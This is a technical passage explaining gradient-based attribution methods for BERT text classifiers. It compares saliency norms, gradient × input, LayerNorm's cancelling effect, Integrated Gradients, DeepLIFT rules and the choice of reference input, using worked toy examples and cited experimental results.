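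In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied the plain gradient to three recurrent networks, an older kind of model that reads a sentence word by word. For "I hate the movie", the gradient was largest at "hate" in all three. But for "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network had large gradients only in the second clause, even though it correctly classified the sentence as very negative. It predicted "positive" when given the second clause alone, so the first clause must have decided the label despite its low saliency. Li and colleagues concluded that the gradient is only a rough approximation and may fail when a model is highly non-linear.

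### From 768 slopes to one number

Li and colleagues plotted every coordinate separately, which would be unreadable for BERT. Three common ways of reducing a token's slopes g₁, …, g₇₆₈ to one score are

$$L_1=\sum_k |g_k|,\qquad L_2=\sqrt{\sum_k g_k^2},\qquad \text{mean}=\frac{1}{768}\sum_k g_k .$$

The L2 norm is the fastest rate at which the logit can change when the embedding moves a given distance in any direction. The L1 norm is the fastest rate when every coordinate may move by the same small amount, up or down. The mean is proportional to the rate when all coordinates rise together. Two gradients with four coordinates instead of 768 show how the choice affects a ranking:

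| Gradient | L1 | L2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −3, 0, 0) | 6 | 4.24 | 0 |
| (2, 2, −2, −2) | 8 | 4.00 | 0 |

L1 ranks the second token higher and L2 the first, while the mean gives both a score of zero.

With BERT, the mean gradient over a token's 768 embedding coordinates is zero because LayerNorm subtracts the mean of its input. Adding the same number c to every coordinate of the token's summed embedding raises that mean by c, so LayerNorm's output and the logit stay the same. The slope in this direction, which is the sum of the slopes along all 768 coordinates, is therefore zero. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization*, as part of a theorem about why LayerNorm helps training. The word embedding is one of the three vectors in the sum, so it has the same gradient, and any differences between tokens' mean gradients are rounding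 errors. Taking the gradient after the first LayerNorm avoids the exact zero, but positive and negative slopes can still cancel.

Researchers have nevertheless used the mean. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists the sum, which ranks tokens in the same order as the mean, as a common way to combine slopes. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues tested the mean on BERT classifiers with planted shortcuts. The mean ranked the planted tokens highest 34% to 46% of the time, compared with 87% or more for L1 and L2.

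L1 is more practical than L2 for words that BERT splits into pieces, because the L1 norms of the pieces' gradients add up to the L1 norm of the whole word's gradient. L2 norms don't add up like this, but their squares do, so Arras and colleagues used either L1 or squared L2. Squaring keeps the order of single tokens but exaggerates their differences, so a token with twice the gradient norm gets four times the score.

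### Logits or probabilities

For a classifier with one output z and probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the chain rule gives

$$\nabla p=p\,(1-p)\,\nabla z .$$

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every token, so taking the gradient of the probability instead of the logit changes the scale of the scores but not their order. For "not good" in the toy example, p is 0.18 and the factor is 0.15, so the gradient shrinks from (−1, −3.5) to about (−0.15, −0.52). Bastings and colleagues, whose classifiers also had a single output, found that the choice made no difference for L1 or L2 saliency, or for gradient × input.

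The choice between logit and probability can matter when each class has its own logit. With two classes, the gradient of the first class's probability is p₁p₂(∇z₁ − ∇z₂), so a token can score high because it lowers the other class's logit, without affecting the logit the user asked about. Simonyan and colleagues had a similar reason for using raw class scores to generate images typical of a class, since a probability can rise just because the other classes' scores fall. Probabilities also flatten near 0 and 1, which makes scores hard to compare between texts. At p₁ = 0.999, the factor p₁p₂ is only about 0.001.

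### What happens to the sign

In the toy function F(g, n) = 2g − 0.5n − 3gn, each word has a single coordinate. The slopes are

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial g}=2-3n,\qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial n}=-0.5-3g ,$$

which are −1 and −3.5 for "not good". Saliency keeps only the sizes, 1 for "good" and 3.5 for "not". A user can see that "not" matters more but can't tell that both words push towards the negative class. Gradient × input multiplies the slopes by the inputs, both of which are 1, and so keeps the signs.

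These scores equal the leave-one-out scores because F is linear in g when n is fixed, and linear in n when g is fixed. They therefore also count the interaction twice. In BERT, the logit changes nonlinearly as an embedding shrinks, so gradient × input and leave-one-out can differ widely.

### Saturation

A function saturates when it levels off, so that more of the same evidence hardly changes the output. Suppose a review contains one strongly positive word and the logit is 3 tanh(4t), where t is how much of the word is present. The function tanh rises steeply at first, then flattens near 1.

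| t | Logit | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 2.28 | 5.04 |
| 0.5 | 2.89 | 0.85 |
| 1 (actual text) | 3.00 | 0.02 |

Gradient × input gives the word a score of only 0.02, even though removing it would lower the logit by 3, because the predicted probability is already close to 1. Leave-one-out captures the word's effect here, but it fails when either of two words is enough to support the prediction, as with "superb" and "excellent" in the earlier example.

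Gradients can also be too large. If the logit is 0 until t reaches 0.99 and then rises with a slope of 100, it is 1 for the full word, so removing the word lowers it by 1, but gradient × input gives 100. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe both problems in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*, and add that the gradients of a single text are noisy. Their method, LAFA, smooths a text's saliency scores by adding information from similar texts in the dataset. They argue that this remains faithful because the model was trained on the same data. That argument is weak for explaining a single prediction, since a word may matter in similar reviews but not in this one.

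### Why LayerNorm cancels gradient × input

Gradient × input measures what happens when an embedding grows or shrinks, but LayerNorm removes almost all effects of such scaling. If a token's summed embedding x is multiplied by t, LayerNorm gives

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(t\,x)_j=\gamma_j\,\frac{t\,(x_j-\mu)}{\sqrt{t^2\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta_j .$$

Without ε, the two factors of t would cancel completely. With ε, the slope of t/√(t²σ² + ε) at t = 1 is ε/(σ² + ε)^(3/2). Writing n for the normalised vector before γ and β, the chain rule gives

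$$\nabla_x z\cdot x=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}\;\nabla_n z\cdot n .$$

BERT's usual ε is 10⁻¹². If the variance σ² is 0.01, a score of 2 just after LayerNorm becomes 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ just before it. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so most of what remains is rounding error, and every token gets a score near zero regardless of its importance.

Software often multiplies the gradient by the word embedding alone, leaving out the position and segment embeddings. This score need not be near zero, but the scores for the three embeddings must still add up to nearly zero. If the word embedding scores +0.8, the position and segment embeddings together score about −0.8. The word embedding's score measures how the model's output changes as the word's share of the combined embedding grows, which is harder to interpret as the word's contribution.

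LayerNorm distorts saliency scores but doesn't make them useless. Making a summed embedding ten times longer makes its gradient ten times smaller, so two tokens can have the same effect on the layers above and still get different saliency scores.

### Ali and colleagues' remedy

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) traced where gradient × input violates conservation inside transformers. Conservation requires the scores at each stage to add up to the same total, so that the input tokens' scores add up to the output. LayerNorm breaks this badly, because the sum of the scores below a LayerNorm is the sum above it times 1 − σ²/(σ² + ε), the factor derived earlier. Taking scores after the first LayerNorm doesn't solve the problem, because each of BERT's twelve layers contains two more.

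Attention breaks conservation too. An attention head computes each new vector yⱼ as a weighted average of the vectors xᵢ. If the weights were fixed, the total would pass through unchanged, but they also depend on the tokens. Writing R for gradient × input, and assuming that the vectors and the raw attention scores q average to zero, Ali and colleagues derived

$$\sum_i R(x_i)+\sum_j R(x'_j)=\sum_j R(y_j)+2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q,x)^{\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

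Here f is the model's output and x′ⱼ are the vectors that attend, which in BERT are the same as xᵢ. The last term appears when tokens with high attention scores also differ in content from the others. It has a factor of 2 because each raw score is a product involving two vectors, and scaling either one changes the score. As a result, the explanation can give some heads too much or too little weight.

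"XAI for Transformers: Better Explanations through Conservative Propagation" proposes holding the attention weights and LayerNorm's factor 1/√(σ² + ε) constant during the backward pass, at their values for the text in question. Both operations then behave like linear ones, so gradient × input preserves the total attribution through them. The prediction doesn't change. In the paper's tests, the attributions summed to a value much closer to the model's output, though not exactly equal to it, probably because the network's constant terms also account for part of the output.

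They tested the remedy on seven text datasets. They started with a text of only "unknown" tokens, restored the real tokens in order of importance, and recorded the probability of the correct class. The table gives the area under this curve, where higher is better.

| Dataset | Random order | Gradient × input | Attention held constant | LayerNorm factor held constant | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
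| IMDB film reviews | 0.673 | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.664 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Tweets, emotion | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Tweets, hate | 0.640 | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| Tweets, sentiment | 0.484 | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| Meld-S dialogue | 0.460 | 0.591 | 0.594 | 0.632 | 0.635 |
| Semaine dialogue | 0.432 | 0.529 | 0.544 | 0.593 | 0.606 |

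Most of the improvement came from the change to LayerNorm. Holding only the attention weights constant helped less, and on IMDB it made the result slightly worse. With the remedy, an explanation took 0.012 seconds, compared with 0.017 for ordinary gradient × input.

However, these models took their tokenizer and embeddings from BERT but were not fully pre-trained BERTs. Their accuracy on SST-2 was 81.3%, compared with 93.1% for the BERT classifier of Bastings and colleagues. Ordinary gradient × input also did far better than a random order here, so its scores were evidently not just rounding error at the point where Ali and colleagues computed them.

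Later researchers have mostly disputed the treatment of attention. Holding the attention weights constant ignores any influence a word has by changing where other tokens attend, which might be part of how "not" affects the prediction. In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues proposed AttnLRP, which also passes credit back through the attention weights. Where two quantities are multiplied, it splits the credit equally between them. They reported better results with AttnLRP than with Ali and colleagues' rule.

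*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) shows that the result of equal splitting can depend on the order of multiplication. For example, if 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 is computed as (2 × 3) × 4, the three numbers get 6, 6 and 12, but if it is computed as 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in either case.

You et al. then compared both rules with leave-one-out on a fine-tuned BERT-base. On SST, the average correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 with attention held constant and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On IMDB the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. The gain from holding attention constant came mainly from the middle and later layers, where they suggest that gradients through the softmax are a poor guide to what happens when a token is removed. But AttnLRP did slightly better on SST when they removed tokens in order of importance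 and measured the effect.

### Is sensitivity the same as importance?

The main objection to saliency is that the points close to "good" in BERT's 768-dimensional space generally don't correspond to any word, so no edit to the text could produce them. The slope there may therefore be a poor measure of how the word "good" affects the prediction.

F shows how far apart the two can be. For the text "good", where g is 1 and n is 0, the slopes are 2 for "good" and −3.5 for "not". The output is most sensitive to a word that isn't in the text. A real BERT gives no score to absent words, but the same thing can happen within an embedding, where the logit may respond strongly to a coordinate whose value is zero. Bastings and Filippova make this distinction between how strongly a model responds to changes in a word and how much the word contributed to the prediction. (They call the second "saliency",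 which here means the first.)

Gradient × input partly answers this objection. It multiplies the slope by n, so "not" gets a score of 0 in this example. But it still assumes that the slope at the full text holds all the way down to an empty embedding, which the saturation example shows can be very wrong. Applying it to BERT also requires dealing with LayerNorm first. Arras and colleagues describe the trade-off: ordinary gradients leave the model unchanged but explain its slopes, while methods like Ali and colleagues' explain the logit itself by treating parts of the model as linear.

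Plain saliency also works better in some tests than the objection would suggest. In Bastings and colleagues' experiments, it was the best method for finding planted shortcuts in BERT. Its scores are easiest to defend as a quick way to find candidate words. Deleting the top five words one at a time and rerunning the classifier takes five more calls, and also shows the direction of each word's effect.

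## Measuring the change from a reference input: Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT compare the text with a reference input, an "empty" text that the user chooses, and divide the difference between the model's two outputs among the tokens. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along the path from the reference to the text. DeepLIFT replaces gradients with ratios of the full change in output to the full change in input.

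### The case for a reference

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) points out that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with one where the cause was absent. Similarly, the question of why a logit is 3 has no clear answer until we choose a value to compare it with. A reference input provides that value. If the logit for an empty text is 0.2, for example, the question becomes why the logit is 3 rather than 0.2.

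A reference also helps with saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that if an input and its reference differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. Gradient × input can break this rule because it gives a score of zero when the function is flat at the input.

Completeness goes further and requires all the scores to add up to the change in output. If the logit is 0.2 for the reference input and 3 for the review, the scores sum to 2.8, and a token with a score of 1.4 accounts for half the change. Saliency scores are not in the same unit as the output. The unit matters most when people use the output as a quantity, such as an estimated insurance premium.

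Completeness alone does not determine the scores, however. As Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, note, there are infinitely many ways to divide one number among several features. A method that gave the whole change to the first token of every text would be complete. In the toy function F(g, n) = 2g − 0.5n − 3gn, the first term clearly belongs to "good" and the second to "not", but the interaction term of −3 belongs to both:

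| Share of the −3 given to "good" | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Half | +0.5 | −2 | −1.5 |
| None | +2 | −3.5 | −1.5 |

Deng and colleagues propose crediting an interaction only to the features that take part in it. This rule excludes the first-token method but allows all three rows of the table.

### Integrated Gradients step by step

Let x be the embeddings of the actual text and x′ those of the reference. Integrated Gradients moves from x′ to x in a straight line, collecting the gradient on the way. The score of coordinate i is

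$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The input is the reference at α = 0 and the actual text at α = 1. In between, every token's embedding is a fraction α of the way from its reference value to its actual value. A token's score is the sum of the attributions for its 768 embedding coordinates.

For "not good" with the reference (0, 0), the path consists of the points (α, α), and the scores are

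$$\text{“good”: }\int_0^1(2-3\alpha)\,d\alpha=+0.5,\qquad \text{“not”: }\int_0^1(-0.5-3\alpha)\,d\alpha=-2 .$$

The attributions add up to −1.5, the difference between F for "not good" and F for the empty text. The slope for "good" is +2 at the start of the path and −1 at the end, so its attribution of +0.5 is the average of the two slopes.

A computer can't solve the integral exactly for BERT, so it adds up gradients at m points along the line:

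$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)\approx(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}.$$

On F, the result depends on the number of steps as follows.

| Steps | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −3.5 | −4.5 |
| 10 | 0.35 | −2.15 | −1.80 |
| 50 | 0.47 | −2.03 | −1.56 |
| 300 | 0.495 | −2.005 | −1.51 |
| Exact integral | 0.5 | −2 | −1.5 |

With one step and a reference of zero, Integrated Gradients is the same as gradient × input. Computing the slopes at the middle of each step rather than the end usually gives a better approximation, and for F a single midpoint gives the exact answer.

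Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass. By completeness, the scores should add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the reference, so their sum can be used to check whether there are enough steps. For the saturated logit 3 tanh(4t), where gradient × input gave 0.02 instead of 3, the sum is 2.70 with 20 steps and 2.98 with 300.

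They also tried the method on a network that classified questions by the type of answer they call for. As expected, it gave high scores to "how many" in questions with numeric answers. It also gave the name "charles" a high score for predicting a yes-or-no answer, probably because of an accident in the training data. Such highlights can help a developer find a fault, but the sensible ones show only that the explanation is plausible.

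### What the axioms establish

Sundararajan and colleagues chose to argue from axioms because they distrusted experiments. If masking the top-scoring pixels lowers a network's output, the scores may be right, or the network may simply be reacting to an image unlike any in its training data. They could think of no experiment that would separate faults of the attribution method from faults of the model or of the altered inputs. They therefore asked which methods always have these four properties:

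- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.
- A feature that has no effect on the function scores zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores.
- Completeness.

Friedman proved in 2004, in a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, that the methods that qualify are those that integrate gradients along some path from the reference to the input, or average the results of several paths. On F, a path that adds "good" first and "not" second gives +2 and −3.5, and the opposite order gives −1 and −0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues add a symmetry requirement: if swapping two features never changes the function's output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference, they must get equal scores. Among single paths, only the straight line always satisfies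 this requirement.

Shapley values, which average over all the orders in which features can be added, are also symmetric. For F they match the Integrated Gradients values, +0.5 and −2, but the two methods can differ. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the entire path. Shapley values give each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They favour Integrated Gradients partly because it needs fewer runs of the network, and partly because Shapley values require mixtures of input and reference that may never have appeared in the network's training data.

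*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives further sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies. But a user who accepts every axiom can still get very different scores depending on the reference input.

### Choosing a reference for BERT

The scores for F depend on the reference. Compared with the empty text, "good" scores +0.5 and "not" −2. If the reference is the text "not", only "good" changes, so it gets the full difference of −1 and "not" gets 0. If the reference is "good", then "not" gets −3.5 and "good" gets 0. All three results are complete. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which set out the current form of DeepLIFT, advises users to ask what they want to measure differences against and, in some cases, to compute scores against several references.

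Sundararajan and colleagues want a neutral reference, with an output near zero and no signal. The near-zero output lets the scores explain the model's output for the input itself, not just its difference from the reference output. An image altered by a tiny, carefully designed perturbation can have an output of zero for "elephant", but it would be a bad reference because the scores would partly reflect the perturbation. A fine-tuned BERT may not give an output near zero for an empty text. If the logit for "positive" is 1.5 for the reference and 2 for a glowing review, the scores of the review's words add up to only 0.5.

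"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced Integrated Gradients, recommends an all-zero embedding as the reference input for text. No token has this embedding, but the paper argues that training tends to leave unimportant words with short embeddings, so a zero embedding represents a word with no importance. The paper's text models were a convolutional network and an LSTM. The argument is weaker for BERT because LayerNorm largely removes differences in the length of the summed embeddings.

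LayerNorm also causes a numerical problem if one sets the whole summed embedding to zero. The path then only scales each embedding up from zero, and LayerNorm cancels such scaling almost completely, as the derivation for gradient × input showed. With an embedding variance of 0.01 and BERT's usual ε, nearly all the change in the output happens before α reaches 0.0001. A sum with 300 steps takes its first gradient at α = 0.0033, so it misses this change. The scores are then close to zero and don't add up to the change in the logit, which the completeness check will reveal. Setting only the word embeddings to zero avoids the problem, because the position and segment embeddings remain. Starting the path after the first LayerNorm also avoids it.

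The reference can be filled with [PAD] or [MASK] tokens, which at least have real embeddings. [PAD] fills up short texts when BERT processes several texts together, and an attention mask normally hides it from the other tokens, so BERT isn't trained on rows of visible [PAD] tokens. [MASK] is absent from fine-tuning, and even pre-training doesn't include texts made up entirely of [MASK] tokens. Users usually keep [CLS] and [SEP] in either kind of reference. These two tokens then score exactly zero because their embeddings don't change, whatever their role in the model.

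The choice of reference also matters when applying Integrated Gradients to parts of BERT. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) computed scores separately for the attention step and for the small network that follows it in each layer of BERT-base, then checked whether the two sets combined into the scores for the whole layer. The reference for the attention step had the largest effect on the agreement, while the reference for the small network hardly mattered. One of the best references for attention was the embedding of the token whose new vector they were explaining, which amounts to comparing the input with a text that repeats that token.

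### Points that correspond to no text

The points between the reference and the text are artificial, whichever reference is used. There is generally no word halfway between the embeddings of [MASK] and "good", and at that point every other token is also halfway to its own embedding. BERT was not trained on such inputs, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it processes language. With 300 steps, 299 of the gradients come from such inputs. The same objection applies to saliency, although saliency takes its gradient at the actual text.

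In 2021, Sanyal and Ren proposed Discretized Integrated Gradients, which uses a path that stays closer to real words than a straight line does. For each token, the method looks for a chain of vocabulary words whose embeddings lie between the reference and the token. It then shifts these embeddings slightly so that each coordinate only increases or only decreases along the path, and computes gradients at the shifted points. The words at each step still don't form a sensible text, and the user has to choose how to search for the chain.

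Sequential Integrated Gradients (Enguehard, 2023) changes one token at a time. To score "good", it replaces that token with [MASK], moves its embedding back to its actual value, and leaves the rest of the text unchanged, so the context is always real. But a token's coordinate scores sum to the integral of the slope along this path, which equals the logit for the full text minus the logit with the token masked. This difference is the leave-one-out score, which needs only one extra run of the model instead of a whole path of gradients. On F, the method gives −1 and −3.5, so the scores do not satisfy completeness for the text as a whole.

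### DeepLIFT: whole changes instead of slopes

DeepLIFT runs the network once on the reference and once on the actual text, and records how much each internal value changes between the two. If t is a neuron's value for the text and t⁰ its value for the reference, the difference-from-reference is Δt = t − t⁰. The neuron's inputs xᵢ receive contributions C that add up to this difference:

$$\sum_i C_{x_i\to t}=\Delta t .$$

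Shrikumar and colleagues call this "summation-to-delta", and it is completeness applied to every neuron. They then define a multiplier, which plays the part of a slope but covers the whole change, and a chain rule for combining multipliers across layers:

$$m_{x\to t}=\frac{C_{x\to t}}{\Delta x},\qquad m_{x\to z}=\sum_k m_{x\to y_k}\,m_{y_k\to z}.$$

Here the yₖ are the neurons that lie between x and z.

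With these definitions, one backward pass gives the scores of all inputs. In a weighted sum, each input's multiplier is its weight. For a function of a single input, such as ReLU, tanh or the sigmoid, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to Δy/Δx. If Δx is close to zero, the rule uses the ordinary gradient instead, to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

A small network with one ReLU can implement the earlier classifier, which outputs 1 if a review contains "superb" or "excellent". Its inputs s and e are 1 if "superb" and "excellent", respectively, are present and 0 otherwise. The network computes u = 1 − s − e, then h = max(0, u), then y = 1 − h. The values for a review with both words and a reference with neither are as follows.

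| Quantity | Reference | Review | Difference | Multiplier to the next quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s ("superb") | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| e ("excellent") | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| u | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0.5 |
| h | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 1 | |

The ReLU's multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5, although its slope at u = −1 is zero. Multiplying along the chain gives (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5 for each word. The two scores add up to the output of 1, whereas gradient × input and leave-one-out both give each word 0.

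DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in scores. Suppose y = max(0, x − 10), with a reference of x = 0. At x = 9.9, gradient × input gives x a score of 0. At x = 10.1, it gives x a score of 10.1, although y is only 0.1, because it leaves out the bias of −10. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives x a score of 0.1 at x = 10.1.

### Positive and negative parts: the RevealCancel rule

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule can hide the contributions of inputs that cancel each other out. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with min(x₁, x₂), the function Sundararajan and colleagues also use. A network can compute it as x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂). The ReLU's output is 0 at both the input (1, 3) and the reference (0, 0), so its multiplier is 0 and the rule attributes the whole change in the network's output to x₁. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading because the minimum depends on both inputs.

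Their RevealCancel rule separates the positive part of a neuron's input change, Δx⁺, from the negative part, Δx⁻. It then asks what each adds to the output f before and after the other has arrived, and averages:

$$\Delta y^{+}=\tfrac12\bigl[f(x^0+\Delta x^+)-f(x^0)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[f(x^0+\Delta x^++\Delta x^-)-f(x^0+\Delta x^-)\bigr].$$

The formula for Δy⁻ swaps the positive and negative parts. Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ are the Shapley values of a game in which these two parts are the players. In the example, the positive part is 1 and the negative part is −3, so Δy⁺ is 0.5 and Δy⁻ is −0.5 at the ReLU, and x₁ and x₂ each receive a score of 0.5.

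The two papers agree on the arithmetic but disagree about which result is right. Both results are defensible. Raising x₂ from 3 to 4 has no effect on the minimum, which supports a score of 0. But if x₂ had stayed at 0, the minimum would have too, which supports giving x₂ some credit. RevealCancel also has a drawback. When a ReLU stays off because its input is only noise, RevealCancel may give credit to the noise's positive and negative parts, while Rescale gives the noise none.

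Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, compared these rules on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They reset a tenth of a layer's neurons to their reference values and checked how well the sum of those neurons' scores predicted the change in output. In the second layer, the average error was 146 for DeepLIFT with its default mixture of the two rules, and about 255 for Rescale alone, for Integrated Gradients and for gradient × difference-from-reference. The improvement therefore came from RevealCancel, not from using a reference. DeepLIFT took 15 seconds and Integrated Gradients with ten steps took 564 seconds, though they note that better batching would shorten the second time. They still don't recommend DeepLIFT in every case, because it lacks implementation invariance.

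For DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues also advise explaining logits rather than probabilities. Suppose the probability is σ(x₁ + x₂), where σ is the sigmoid, and the reference input is (0, 0). At (100, 0), x₁ scores 0.5. At (100, 100), each feature scores only 0.25, because the probability was already close to 1 and completeness requires the scores to sum to its total change, which is still 0.5. On the logit scale, x₁ scores 100 both times. For a classifier with several classes, Shrikumar and colleagues subtract a token's average contribution over all classes from its contribution to each class, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

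### Why BERT is awkward for DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT's 2017 rules cover weighted sums and functions of one input, but BERT also uses operations that they don't cover. Its attention layers compute a raw score for each pair of tokens by multiplying two vectors that both depend on the text. Softmax then turns the raw scores into weights, each of which depends on all the scores, and the layer multiplies these weights by a third set of vectors. LayerNorm divides by a standard deviation that depends on all 768 coordinates of a token's vector.

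An earlier version of DeepLIFT did have a rule for products. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, expand the change in a product ab as

$$\Delta(ab)=b^0\,\Delta a+a^0\,\Delta b+\Delta a\,\Delta b$$

and split the last term equally, so that the multiplier of a is b⁰ + ½Δb. The 2017 paper does not include this rule.

Its absence matters for F, which contains the product gn. If software uses the plain gradient for the product, the multiplier of g is the actual value of n, which is 1, and vice versa. Each word then gets the whole −3 from the product, and the scores are −1 and −3.5. They sum to −4.5 instead of −1.5, so the result is no longer complete. With the equal split, each multiplier is 0.5 and each word gets −1.5 from the product, which restores the scores of +0.5 and −2.

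Arkhangelskaia and Dutta (2019), in *Whatcha lookin' at?*, applied DeepLIFT to a BERT that answers questions about a paragraph. PyTorch could not attach DeepLIFT's rules to modules as complex as BERT's, so they rewrote the backward pass by hand. They also changed the propagation algorithm to save memory, but they don't state how they split a product's contribution between its factors. For the question "when did beyonce start becoming popular?", the high scores fell on separator tokens and punctuation in the early layers and on the answer, "late 1990s", at the output. Arkhangelskaia and Dutta interpret this as a shift in the model's attention that resembles human reasoning. They reported no check that the scores added up to the change in the model's output from the reference, or that removing high-scoring tokens changed the answer, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

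Captum, a widely used PyTorch library, applies the Rescale rule to a fixed list of layer types, including softmax. For softmax, it computes the ratio Δy/Δx separately for each entry and then subtracts the average of the results, which generally changes the total that the ratios preserve. Common BERT implementations also compute softmax inside attention with a function call rather than a separate layer, so Captum uses the ordinary gradient there instead of its rule. It also uses the ordinary gradient for LayerNorm, which isn't on the list, and for the products in attention. "DeepLIFT" scores for BERT may therefore be partly gradient × difference-from-reference. Captum can report the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output, which is worth checking.

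In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) developed a fuller set of rules for VMamba, an image classifier without BERT-style attention. For a product of two factors, they split the credit equally. For a product of three, they give each factor its own first-order term, half of each interaction with one other factor, and a third of the interaction among all three. They treat LayerNorm as a product of the centred vector and a shared scaling factor, split the credit equally between them, and pass the scaling factor's share back through the variance. The scores then add up to the change in the logit, apart from rounding.

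Softmax consists of exponentials, a sum and a division, so similar rules could in principle cover all of BERT. The resulting scores might not be more faithful, however. Kakati and Puhan describe completeness as an accounting property that doesn't establish faithfulness. In their tests, the new method beat MambaLRP, a rival that passes the logit back through the network, when they replaced pixels with an average colour, but it was no better when they blurred the pixels.

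### Same function, different scores

DeepLIFT's chain rule creates a further problem. Ordinary gradients obey the chain rule exactly, however one divides the computation into steps, but ratios of whole changes don't. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two networks that give identical outputs for every input:

$$f=\max\bigl(0,\;\max(0,x_1)-1-\max(0,x_2)\bigr),\qquad g=\max\bigl(0,\;\max(0,x_1-1)-\max(0,x_2)\bigr).$$

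The functions f and g both output 1 at (3, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in f, but 2 and −1 in g. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both, because it uses only the gradients of the overall function.

The earlier example of 2 × 3 × 4, here written x₁x₂x₃, shows a similar failure for products. You et al. devised it for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output itself back through the network layer by layer. DeepLIFT's equal split with a reference of zero would give the same results, which depend on the order of multiplication, unlike those of Integrated Gradients.

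| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal splitting, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal splitting, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Kakati and Puhan's rule for three factors also gives 8 each, but only if the software treats the product as a single operation.

DeepLIFT is supposed to describe the computation inside a particular network, so its explanations can reasonably differ between two networks whose intermediate steps really differ. This justification is less convincing when a programmer only regroups a multiplication or a software update merges two operations, because the explanation of a decision then changes even though the classifier behaves exactly as before.

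Implementation invariance doesn't guarantee a good explanation, though. You et al. built two small image classifiers that had the same weights and a simplified attention layer without softmax, and differed only in the order of multiplication. LRP scores for the two correlated at 0.79, while Integrated Gradients gave identical scores. But the correlation between Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out was −0.37.

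Integrated Gradients also did worse than both versions of LRP in their comparison with leave-one-out on BERT-base, where they removed tokens by hiding them from attention. The average correlations were:

| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| LRP with credit through attention weights (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| LRP with attention weights held constant | 0.52 | 0.26 |

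On these reviews, Integrated Gradients scores had essentially no correlation with the effect of removing a single token. Part of the gap follows from the definitions, since a complete method can't match leave-one-out when words interact. But on F, both methods still rank "not" well ahead of "good", so interactions alone need not bring the correlation down to zero. The gradients at artificial points or the choice of reference may also have contributed, and a different reference might have given a different result.

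### An impossibility theorem and its limits

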